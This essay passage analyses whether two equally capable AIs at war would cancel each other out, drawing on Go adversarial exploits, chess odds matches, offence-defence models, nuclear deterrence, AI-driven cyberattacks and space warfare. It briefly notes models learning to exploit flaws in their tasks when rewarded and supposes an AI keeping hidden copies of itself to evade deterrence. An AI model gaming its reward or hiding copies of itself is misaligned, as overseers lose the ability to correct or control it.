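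Tseng and colleagues suspect that these programs' weaknesses come from how they learn. A program that plays only itself always faces an opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way. It may learn a way of judging whether stones are safe that works in all its own games but fails badly elsewhere. If so, two equally strong AIs that trained mostly against themselves could each have a serious weakness that their training never exposed.

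Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but Nim gives a reason to expect trouble in other games. In chess or Go, a player who can't see a small part of the board can usually still get some idea of who is winning. In Nim, covering one pile can remove every clue, because the result depends on whether certain totals are odd or even. Neural networks are bad at learning such rules. *Impartial Games* reports that its program could cope only with fewer than ten piles, when one might have expected fifty or more. An engine can therefore excel at positions that can be judged by rough impressions and still fail at others.

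### The spinning top

The Go attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats an amateur, and the same amateur beats the attacker. Where such cycles are common, two players with equal ratings can have a very one-sided record against each other.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that cycles become rare among the best players. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is overall strength and width is the number of cycles at that strength. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The middle is wide because players of moderate skill have many styles that beat one another in cycles. Near the top, style matters less and the stronger player wins.

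"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a game can have a huge number of players of middling skill who beat one another in cycles. In the proof, players use their early moves to send coded messages that identify them. Both then look up who is supposed to win in a table they all share, and the designated loser throws the game. The table can assign any results, including ones that put all the players in a single cycle where each beats the next. The number of such players depends on how much they can signal while either player can still win. It is 47 in noughts and crosses and at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in Go, where they could signal on one half of the board and still decide the game on the other.

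These players lose on purpose, so the proof doesn't cover the narrow top. Czarnecki and colleagues instead support that part with measurements in nine games, all of which showed the expected shape. Cycles also have to vanish at perfect play, because a perfect player never loses a game pair and so can't be part of one. The important question is how close to perfect a player has to be before cycles become rare.

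Go is a hard case for the account, because KataGo is superhuman and is still part of a cycle. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat a certain program, and that program beats KataGo. In a simplified version of the model, strategies form layers, and everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one, so a cycle must fit inside a single layer. Either Go doesn't have such layers, or KataGo is in the same layer as the amateurs and the program.

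Czarnecki and colleagues partly anticipated this, warning that training can produce very weak strategies that happen to beat a particular opponent. They pointed to exploits that people had found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. People rarely play such strategies, so these cycles would seldom appear in ordinary games.

The account is consistent with the Go result if the narrow part of the top begins well above KataGo's level. But then it offers little reassurance about superhuman players, because a player could beat every human without having reached the narrow part. Ratings among such players would predict results against familiar styles of play, but could fail to predict results against an opponent trained to find a weakness.

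### Where nobody can count the mistakes

Go is close to an ideal case for training a robust program, because the rules allow a limited set of moves, every game ends with an exact score, and a program can play millions of games against itself. Even with these advantages, KataGo missed an idea that amateurs can learn. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in open-ended applications.

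War has neither a score nor practice games. A simulator can supply the games, but players trained in it also learn to exploit its flaws, as OpenAI's hide-and-seek programs did when they learned to ride on boxes.

AI results from 2026 show a similar divide between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them. In mathematics, where others can verify a proof line by line, an AI model found the faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths. In the nuclear crisis scenarios that Jensen's group wrote, language models often answered the same prompt differently from run to run. The comparison is loose because the models differ and inconsistent answers aren't necessarily wrong. But nobody knows the right answers to those scenarios, so the models' mistakes can't be counted or corrected through training.

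Nishimura-Gasparian's group found that rewarding models for successful reasoning made them exploit flaws in their tasks more often. An AI trained on an imperfect measure of military success might likewise become excellent at raising its score while remaining poor at war.

Two equally capable AIs at war would therefore probably be much further from perfect play than two chess engines are. If the war had a wide draw margin, most of their mistakes might still cancel out or do no lasting harm. Otherwise, the result could depend on which side first found a weakness in the other like the one the ring of stones exposed.

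## How equal rivals must be for skill to cancel out

Real rivals would never be exactly equal, so the idea that skill cancels out is useful only if small differences in skill don't matter. In chess, even fairly large differences matter little if the game starts from a balanced position.

Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 164 Elo points in their match when games began from unbalanced openings, but by only 72 from ordinary ones, according to *Useful data*, a collection of the Stockfish project's test results. The lead can almost vanish between neighbouring versions. In *Stockfish 16 vs Stockfish 15.1*, Kaufman (2023) measured a lead of 45 points from unbalanced openings and 11.5 from a standard set. A lead of 11.5 points means a score of 51.7%, and he expected it to shrink further in slower games.

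In *ELO rating*, a discussion on Lichess, one poster estimates that in games at three minutes a move from a balanced position, only engines more than 200 points below the top of TCEC's rating list would lose to Stockfish even occasionally. A 200-point lead should produce a score of 76%, but ratings earned from unbalanced openings overstate the stronger engine's advantage from balanced ones. The poster gives no table of games, so the threshold is rough. It is consistent with *Mystery engine at CCC*, in which Kaufman (2023) found about 96% draws in rapid games between the engine Dragon 3.2 and seven opponents rated above 3500.

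Stockfish's developers have also matched the program against itself on unequal terms. These are older results, from fast games.

| Advantage of one side | Opponent's time for the game | Favoured side wins | Draws | Favoured side loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 processor threads against 1 | 10 seconds, plus 0.1 a move | 74% | 25% | 0.7% |
| 8 processor threads against 1 | 60 seconds, plus 0.6 a move | 48% | 52% | 0.3% |
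| 8 times as long to think | 60 seconds, plus 0.6 a move | 56% | 43% | 0.5% |

With a minute on the clock, a player with an eighth of its opponent's computing power almost never won, but it still drew half its games because the draw margin helps protect the weaker side from losing.

A contest without draws has no such threshold. By the Elo formula, a 20-point rating lead then wins 53% of games and a 100-point lead wins 64%. So the same two rivals could be effectively equal in one kind of conflict and clearly unequal in another.

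### Giving away a knight, a rook or a queen

Chess players have long evened out games by giving *odds*, meaning the stronger player starts without a piece. Odds games measure how much missing material a gap in skill can make up for.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argued that intelligence has limits because even a superintelligence could not overcome a missing queen in chess. That was reasonable given the results at the time. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), before 2023 the top engines couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving odds. Then the Leela project began training networks specifically for games that they start a piece down.

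Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, has since played three matches against these programs. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he drew a match of very fast "bullet" games in which Leela started without its queen. He lost both blitz matches, 14–2 when Leela started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook.

More time helps the humans a lot. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a rapid match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares blitz with slow games at rook odds. The other two knight-odds results come from Kaufman, who runs the programs, in his reply to M ANSARI in the 2025 forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*.

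| Leela gives | Time per player | Opponents | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | top-50 grandmasters, about 180 games | about 85% | about 15% | 0 |
| knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds | Lenderman | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| knight | 1 hour, plus 30 seconds | the grandmaster Joel Benjamin | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| rook | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds | top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | 39 | 11 | 9 |
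| rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds | players averaging 2166, none a grandmaster | 18 | 8 | 5 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Benjamin played before a major upgrade and the field in the last row was young and probably underrated. Still, the two rook-odds results imply that Leela performed at about 2909 in blitz and 2321 in slow games, a drop of almost 600 points. Leela moved at blitz speed in both. Leela Chess Zero estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2600 would break even with an extra knight, and one rated about 2400 with an extra rook.

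The handicap can be larger in fast games. In March 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat a version of Leela that gives up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that international masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated above 2700 in blitz, finished ahead, 20–14. The next best, Felix Xie, scored 25–32.

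The 2023 paper put AlphaZero's strength at about 3500. If Leela is at a similar level, an extra knight offsets roughly 900 rating points in slow play and an extra rook roughly 1100. This is a loose estimate, because nobody rated 3500 plays in human tournaments and the human and engine rating scales may not match. But it suggests that skill can make up for a lot of missing material only when the gap in skill is enormous.

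When it is behind in material, Leela avoids trades, since being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, and it keeps the position complicated until the human makes a mistake. In the slow games in Jerusalem, nobody won with a Stockfish-measured accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 92%.

Leela can win games at odds because people make mistakes. It plays these games better as it searches more positions, up to roughly 800 a move at queen odds or 20,000 at knight odds. Beyond that it plays worse, and its style starts to resemble that of an ordinary top engine, probably because a deeper search assumes better replies and no longer accounts for which moves a person would find difficult. M ANSARI likewise found full-strength Stockfish quite easy to beat when it starts without a queen.

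Kaufman thinks the method works against programs as well as people. He considers avoiding even trades correct against any opponent, and in his tests the odds programs did far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games. He expects a smaller benefit against traditional engines. The benefit should almost disappear against an equal, because an advantage of 1.5 on Stockfish's scale already wins more than nine in ten games between equals, and a knight is worth far more than that.

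### How many extra drones?

*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* poses the same problem for war. Two AIs, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other with 150, fight with fleets of drones. How many more drones does the less smart AI need to make up the difference?

The essay gives no figure for how equal rivals must be, and one can't be worked out without knowing how much a smarter AI improves its drones. If it made each drone 50% more effective, the other side would need 22% more drones under Lanchester's square law and 50% more under his linear law. But the odds games suggest that skill isn't a fixed multiplier. Leela's skill made up for a missing rook against some of the best players in the world at three minutes a game, and against a much weaker field at ninety minutes. A drone battle that lasts seconds may be more like the three-minute games, while a war decided by production gives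 the less capable side time to check its decisions.

According to the essay, the exchange rate may also change with the level of intelligence, so results from people playing engines may not hold when one superhuman AI plays another. Another prediction in the essay is that the smarter side will choose where to fight. If even one kind of contest heavily rewards intelligence, that side can win there first and use its gains as material in the others.

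The side with more material can also choose to simplify the contest. To beat Leela at queen odds, M ANSARI advises accepting slightly bad trades, and even giving the queen back, if that leaves a simple winning position. The five human winners at rook odds in Jerusalem also won by simplifying. A less capable AI with a larger fleet would do well to look for fights that involve few decisions.

### What has to be equal

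So far "ability" has meant one number, but a contest between AIs would depend on the quality and speed of each side's decisions, the number of copies it runs, its hardware, and what it knows. Two rivals can be equal overall because a lead in one of these makes up for a deficit in another. Their equality then holds only under the conditions in which it was measured.

In ten-second games from unbalanced openings, Stockfish 14 with six times as much time is almost level with Stockfish 17. Slowing both players down sixfold keeps the ratio between their times the same, but they are no longer evenly matched.

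| Stockfish 17's time | Stockfish 14's time | Stockfish 17 wins the pair | Tied | Stockfish 14 wins the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 60 seconds | 28% | 50% | 23% |
| 60 seconds | 360 seconds | 45% | 46% | 9% |

*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* raises a similar question about research, whether a company with a smarter AI and a tenth of its rival's computing power would progress faster. In chess, at least, the answer depends on the pace of the games. Stockfish 17 can match its rival with about a sixth of the time in the fast games and about a sixteenth in the slower ones, so with a tenth it should lose the fast match and win the slow one.

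Extra copies of a player can't fully replace extra speed. When Stockfish ran on eight threads against an opponent that ran on one thread for eight times as long, it scored only 41%. Some work can't be split up because each step depends on the result of the one before. An AI with a thousand copies could supervise a thousand factories at once, but it would take nearly as long as a single copy to finish one long argument.

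A difference in what the players know about each other may be the easiest inequality to miss, because ordinary matches don't reveal it. An otherwise weak program beat KataGo after training with full access to KataGo's network.

### A leader and a laggard

Even two rivals with the same ability in every respect could reach it on different dates. Suppose the laggard arrives L months after the leader. Either can prepare a disabling attack in A months or a defence that stops one in D months. The leader's attack is ready at month A, and the laggard's defence at month L + D. The leader can therefore win if

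A < L + D.

If an attack takes less time to prepare (A) than a defence (D), the leader can win by attacking whatever the lag (L), even if there is none. The leader can also win this way whenever the lag is longer than the attack takes, because the attack arrives before the laggard has caught up. The laggard can win by attacking only if L + A < D, which is much harder to meet.

Nobody knows these times in advance. Suppose an attack takes 6 months on average and a defence 4, each with a standard deviation of 2 months:

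| Lag in months | Chance that the attack is ready first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 12 | over 99.9% |

A lag of a few months turns a contest that favours the defender into one that favours the leader, even though the two sides are equally skilled.

Whether the leader would attack also depends on how it values the possible outcomes. If victory is worth 1 to it, peace 0.5 and a failed attack 0.3, attacking is better than peace when the chance of success is above (0.5 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or 29%, so a one-month lead is enough. If retaliation would make a failed attack worth 0, the chance has to exceed 50%, which takes a lead of more than two months. Doubt about who is ahead also favours defence, since a side that attacks when it is actually behind may be hit while it has no defence. So does the presence of other rivals, because attacking one leaves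 the attacker open to the rest.

The model probably understates the leader's advantage in one respect. It treats attack and defence as two separate projects, but a leader could also use its head start to spy, buy up hardware or slow the laggard down.

### Would a lead grow or disappear?

If AI systems speed up research, the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in ability. Suppose ability, by some suitable measure, doubles every year. The leader is then 1.2 times as capable as a rival three months behind. If ability doubles every two months, the leader is 2.8 times as capable. The leader can also keep its best system for its own research while everyone else works with older ones, which would lengthen the lag. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* describes how a smarter system could build up resources by ordinary means, such as trading or making better products, until it had more than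 its rivals.

However, following usually takes fewer resources than leading. Training Ataraxos cost a tiny fraction of what DeepMind had spent on a weaker Stratego program. Stockfish's developers improved their network with Leela's data. The faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths were available to everyone the day they were published. A laggard with capable AI could also use it to work out how the leader's system was built.

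These examples come from people who share their results, which rivals preparing for war would not do. Secrecy should make leads last longer than in computer chess, though a rival could end a lead overnight by stealing a copy of the leader's system. The thief would then make decisions as good as the leader's but still be behind in hardware, which is much harder to steal.

Outsiders also have trouble telling how long a lead is. The usual method is to count the months until a follower's public model matches the leader's score on some test. This understates the lead if the leader has a better system it hasn't released, and overstates it if the follower has one. In the example above, if a lead that looked like three months was really nine, the attacker's chance would be 99% rather than 64%.

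## Whether real conflict favours attack, defence or stalemate

If two rivals are equally skilled, the result of their conflict should depend on something like the value of a game. Nobody can calculate that for a war, but mathematicians can for some kinds of chase. In a 1951 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Rufus Isaacs described a driver trying to run over a pedestrian on an endless open plain. The car is faster but has to turn in a wide circle, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly.

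### The homicidal chauffeur

Isaacs's *homicidal chauffeur* problem uses a car chasing a pedestrian as a simple model of a missile chasing a more agile target. Both players see everything, never tire and make no mistakes. The key quantities are the ratio of the two speeds, the radius R of the car's tightest turn, and the capture radius r, which is how close the car must get to catch the pedestrian. *Multiplayer Homicidal Chauffeur Reach-Avoid Games*, a 2023 paper, uses the same quantities for a version in which several cars guard an area that pedestrians try to reach.

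Let g be the pedestrian's speed as a fraction of the car's. The pedestrian can escape from at least some starting positions if

r/R < √(1 − g²) + g·arcsin(g) − 1.

For a car with a turning radius of 10 metres, this gives:

| Pedestrian's speed, as a share of the car's | Capture radius above which the car always wins |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 cm |
| 25% | 31 cm |
| 50% | 1.3 m |
| 75% | 3.0 m |
| 90% | 4.4 m |

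If the capture radius is one metre, the car catches anyone who runs at less than about 44% of its speed, wherever they start. (It may have to drive away first to get enough room to turn.)

Against a faster pedestrian, the result depends on the starting position. A curve called the *barrier* encloses a region in front of the car. The car catches any pedestrian who starts inside this region, whatever they do, but one who starts outside it can dodge forever by stepping inside the car's turning circle at the right moment. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (2020) describes similar regions of capture and escape for a chase between two cars. *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (2025) proves that the barrier stays the same if the pedestrian may also slow down.

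Near the barrier, a few centimetres can separate certain capture from certain escape, and a slightly faster pedestrian may escape from a position where a slower one would be caught. So the same kind of contest can favour either side, depending on a few physical quantities. In a real conflict, those quantities are hard to measure and both sides are trying to change them.

### How the balance changes with scale

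The *offence-defence balance* is the cost of attacking successfully relative to the cost of defending successfully. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence, one common measure puts the balance at 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this assumes the ratio would stay the same if both sides doubled their spending, which is often false. For example, attackers can go around a wall that covers half a border, but doubling its length may stop them.

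They give a software example with a fixed number of flaws. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a program has N flaws and each side finds them at random, one for each unit of effort. If the attacker spends A units and the defender D, neither more than N, the attacker ends up with an average of

A × (N − D)/N

zero-days. With ten flaws and five units of effort each, the attacker finds five flaws, and the defender has missed each of them with probability one half. That leaves 2.5 zero-days on average.

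| Effort on each side | Average number of zero-days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99% |
| 5 | 2.5 | over 99% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 99% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

Extra effort on both sides helps the attacker up to five units and the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

The last column is less encouraging for the defender. If one zero-day is enough for a successful attack, the defender gains almost nothing until it has found every flaw. If a program had 1,000 flaws and each side found 99% of them, the attacker would still have about ten zero-days.

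The calculation assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent and that nobody adds new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools might tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. This could matter a lot for equal AIs, because if both found the same flaws in the same order, an attacker that worked no harder than the defender would have no zero-days. But programmers keep writing new code, so the defender also has to find flaws faster than new ones appear.

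Their model of an invasion behaves similarly. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, at most one unit of troops can fight usefully at each, and an attacker needs to outnumber the defenders there by two to one. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has two units, the attacker fills two crossing points, loses 0.4 of a unit at each and gets 1.2 units through. If each side has four units, only 0.8 of a unit gets through, and if each has five, none does.

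Missiles fired at a ship seem to be different, because a larger battle is always worse for the ship. If the ship fires two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, then on average about one missile out of ten gets through, or nine out of a hundred. The ship could change this only by filling the air with so many interceptors that nothing could pass, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, since the interceptors would get in each other's way. Drones can hover and attack several targets in turn, so a large enough defensive swarm might succeed where interceptor missiles fail.

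AI makes it cheaper to run more copies of a program that searches for flaws, and may also make drones cheaper to build. It could therefore change which side has the advantage even without introducing a new kind of weapon.

### Why history doesn't settle it

Tabarrok argued in an essay that the offence-defence balance rarely changes, citing, among other evidence, a graph of deaths in conflict that shows no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths don't measure the balance, and that the graph's logarithmic scale makes the death rate look steadier than it was. It still calls the lack of a trend interesting.

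The First World War shows why deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence. Machine guns and barbed wire made defence easier, which led to years of attrition in which millions died. European powers had not foreseen this. Leaders decide whether to fight partly on what they believe about the balance, so a war can begin because they are wrong about it.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with little spending on arms. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and relatively small. The states do worst in between, where they need large armies to deter attacks and any war is a big one. A shift towards attack could therefore leave the states better or worse off, depending on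 where the balance was before.

Historical wars are also a selected sample, because an attack that would be hopeless or bring ruinous retaliation may never happen. The long peace between nuclear powers is an example.

### Nuclear deterrence

Jervis, one of the founders of offence-defence theory, distinguished the difficulty of attacking from the benefit of moving first, which later writers call a *first-strike advantage*. This advantage can cause a war between equals who would both prefer peace. Suppose whoever strikes first wins 70% of the time, and each side loses 0.1 of the prize by fighting. Striking first is worth 0.6 of the prize to either side, and no division of the prize can give 0.6 to both.

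Some American planners thought they were in a situation like this in the early Cold War. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) describes a 1954 briefing in which a military study group proposed to President Eisenhower that the United States deliberately bring on a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten it. The group argued that war was inevitable and would be worse if it came later.

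Korhonen thinks this argument lost mainly because nobody could rule out retaliation. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, some of its warheads would almost certainly have got through, and losing even one city would have been a disaster. Missile submarines later made a disarming first strike almost impossible. He cites an analysis in which the ability to destroy any ten cities after a surprise attack is an adequate deterrent between the United States and Russia.

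Nuclear weapons produce a stalemate even though almost nothing can stop them. Neither side can protect its cities or destroy all the weapons the other would use to retaliate. Unlike a chess draw, in which both sides have tried to win and failed, this stalemate depends on each side deciding not to attack, and it lasts only while both expect retaliation.

A defender doesn't need many of its weapons to survive. Suppose it has 200, and a surprise attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, two weapons survive on average, and the attacker destroys all 200 only 13% of the time. But suppose the weapons are all on submarines, and the attacker has a new sensor with a 99% chance of revealing every submarine at once. If it can destroy whatever it finds, it disarms the defender 99% of the time. This kind of correlation, which also prevents luck from averaging out in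 a long war, could make a first strike worth attempting.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry that advanced AI might expose submarines, locate mobile missile launchers or build a missile defence good enough to block retaliation. Any of these could give one state what they call a strategic monopoly on power.

They still think a stalemate between states is possible before that happens. They call it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*: a state that tries to dominate the others with AI should expect them to sabotage the project, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. They argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position. The stalemate, like nuclear deterrence, depends on attack being easy. If a state could hide or protect its data centres, its rivals could no longer stop it.

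Two AIs might also be harder to deter than two governments. A government can't move its cities, but an AI could keep hidden copies of itself and might accept losses that no government would. To deter such an AI, a rival would have to threaten to retaliate against something else it values, such as the hardware it needs to pursue its goals.

### Software security with AI on both sides

Software is the closest current test of AI attack against AI defence. Hendrycks and colleagues expect attackers to have the advantage in critical infrastructure because of *patch lag*, the delay between the release of a repair and its installation. Power and water systems often can't shut down for an update, and some run on programs whose makers have gone out of business. They consider frequently updated programs, such as the Chrome browser, more resilient. They also expect attackers to have the advantage in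 biology, because a new pathogen can spread before anyone develops a treatment.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) gives another reason to expect more successful attacks. Many small or unusual systems have been fairly safe because breaking into them took too much manual work. AI agents can do that work with little human effort, even if they aren't expert hackers.

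The best evidence for defence comes from Project Glasswing, which gave some large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that finds software flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these firms with Chinese and Russian ones that had no access. The firms with the model more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of flaws that attackers exploited didn't change.

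Mosk also found that the share of disclosed flaws exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds. Much of that drop came from the firms disclosing many more flaws while attackers exploited about as many as before. The stronger result is that the extra disclosures didn't lead to more attacks. But the defenders had a head start with a better model, so the study doesn't show what happens when both sides have the same one.

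Attackers have since done well with weaker tools. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an investment firm's newsletter, describes an attack in August 2026 on software that manages printers. One person directed a few hundred AI agents to exploit two flaws disclosed four days earlier. The agents ran on a cheap model that anyone can download, and they broke into their first real target in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools.

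That attack exploited public flaws that the victims hadn't yet fixed, so it didn't need a zero-day. Attackers can even use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reports the discovery of an AI system that analyses security updates to work out how to attack machines that haven't installed them.

Flaws are being found and exploited faster, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing the pace of both. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, the flaws AI finds are also more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, quotes a social media estimate that 3% of all critical flaws ever recorded had been found in the previous month. If that is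 roughly right, defenders are still far from having found nearly all of them.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models the race between attackers and defenders in more detail. Each unrepaired flaw attracts attackers, who attract more attackers, while the defender must find and patch flaws. Security can get worse even if both sides improve by the same proportion. In one case, patching keeps up with the attackers, but finding flaws becomes the bottleneck.

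A contest between two equally capable AIs could therefore turn out differently on different systems. Within an hour of a flaw being announced, the attacker might have a working attack and the defender a tested repair. A browser can install the repair that day, but a power station may have to wait months for a shutdown. A more capable AI would help the power station's defender only if it could shorten that wait.

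Optimists mostly expect defence to win later or under certain conditions. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI can ultimately benefit security if defenders adopt it at least as quickly as attackers do. Garfinkel and Dafoe think tools that could find the great majority of flaws, faster than new ones appear, would decisively favour defence. These views are compatible with Hendrycks and colleagues' warning about old infrastructure, because attackers could have the advantage for years before defenders catch up. A war between AIs might happen during those years.

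### War across space

The most detailed argument that defence would beat an equally strong attacker is about wars between galaxies. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagines two civilisations that have each settled a whole galaxy and have nothing left to invent. Their galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart, about the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda.

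An attacker could combine the output of many stars into a laser beam of about 10³⁵ watts. The beam could deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, and would arrive without warning. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit, but a habitat that changes course at random could be almost anywhere by the time the beam arrives.

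Projectiles that travel at close to the speed of light can steer towards a moving target, but the defender may see them coming. The defender can make a projectile miss by using a laser to blind it and push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than the attacker spent on launching it. Invasion ships are an even worse option for the attacker, because they have to carry fuel for braking and are easy to see while they slow down.

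Millidge concludes that an attacker would have to use far more resources than a well-prepared defender and would probably never recover them. The defender has to give up some efficiency by spreading its population and industry over billions of moving habitats instead of gathering them around stars. A less cautious civilisation could lose most of what it has in a surprise attack.

The defender's advantage is smaller over shorter distances. The table compares his two galaxies with two stars five light years apart:

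| | Neighbouring galaxies | Neighbouring stars |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the attacker's information when its laser arrives | 5 million years | 10 years |
| How far a target can drift in that time by changing its speed by 1 metre a second | about 1,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun | about 320,000 km |
| Longest possible warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | about 280,000 years | under 7 months |

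In interstellar space, an attacker has to search an area about 250 billion times smaller. Millidge thinks defence would still have a slight advantage there, but that the contest would be much closer.

Korhonen also expects wars between stars to be rare, but because of the threat of retaliation rather than strong defences. A one-tonne spacecraft at half the speed of light would hit with the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the estimated yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. A civilisation on a single planet would have great trouble stopping it. But the attacker couldn't be sure of destroying everyone able to strike back, so Korhonen thinks a rational attacker would hold off.

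Wiblin, who presents Millidge's argument in a talk, expects a "stable patchwork" in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first. That would give equal rivals lasting shares of the universe, much as Christiano hopes, but the size of those shares would depend on who expanded fastest at the start. Millidge allows for short wars within a galaxy early on, while rival settlers are still close together. Two AIs fighting on Earth would be closer still, and neither could rely on distance for protection, because a signal can reach the other side of the planet in less than a tenth of a second.
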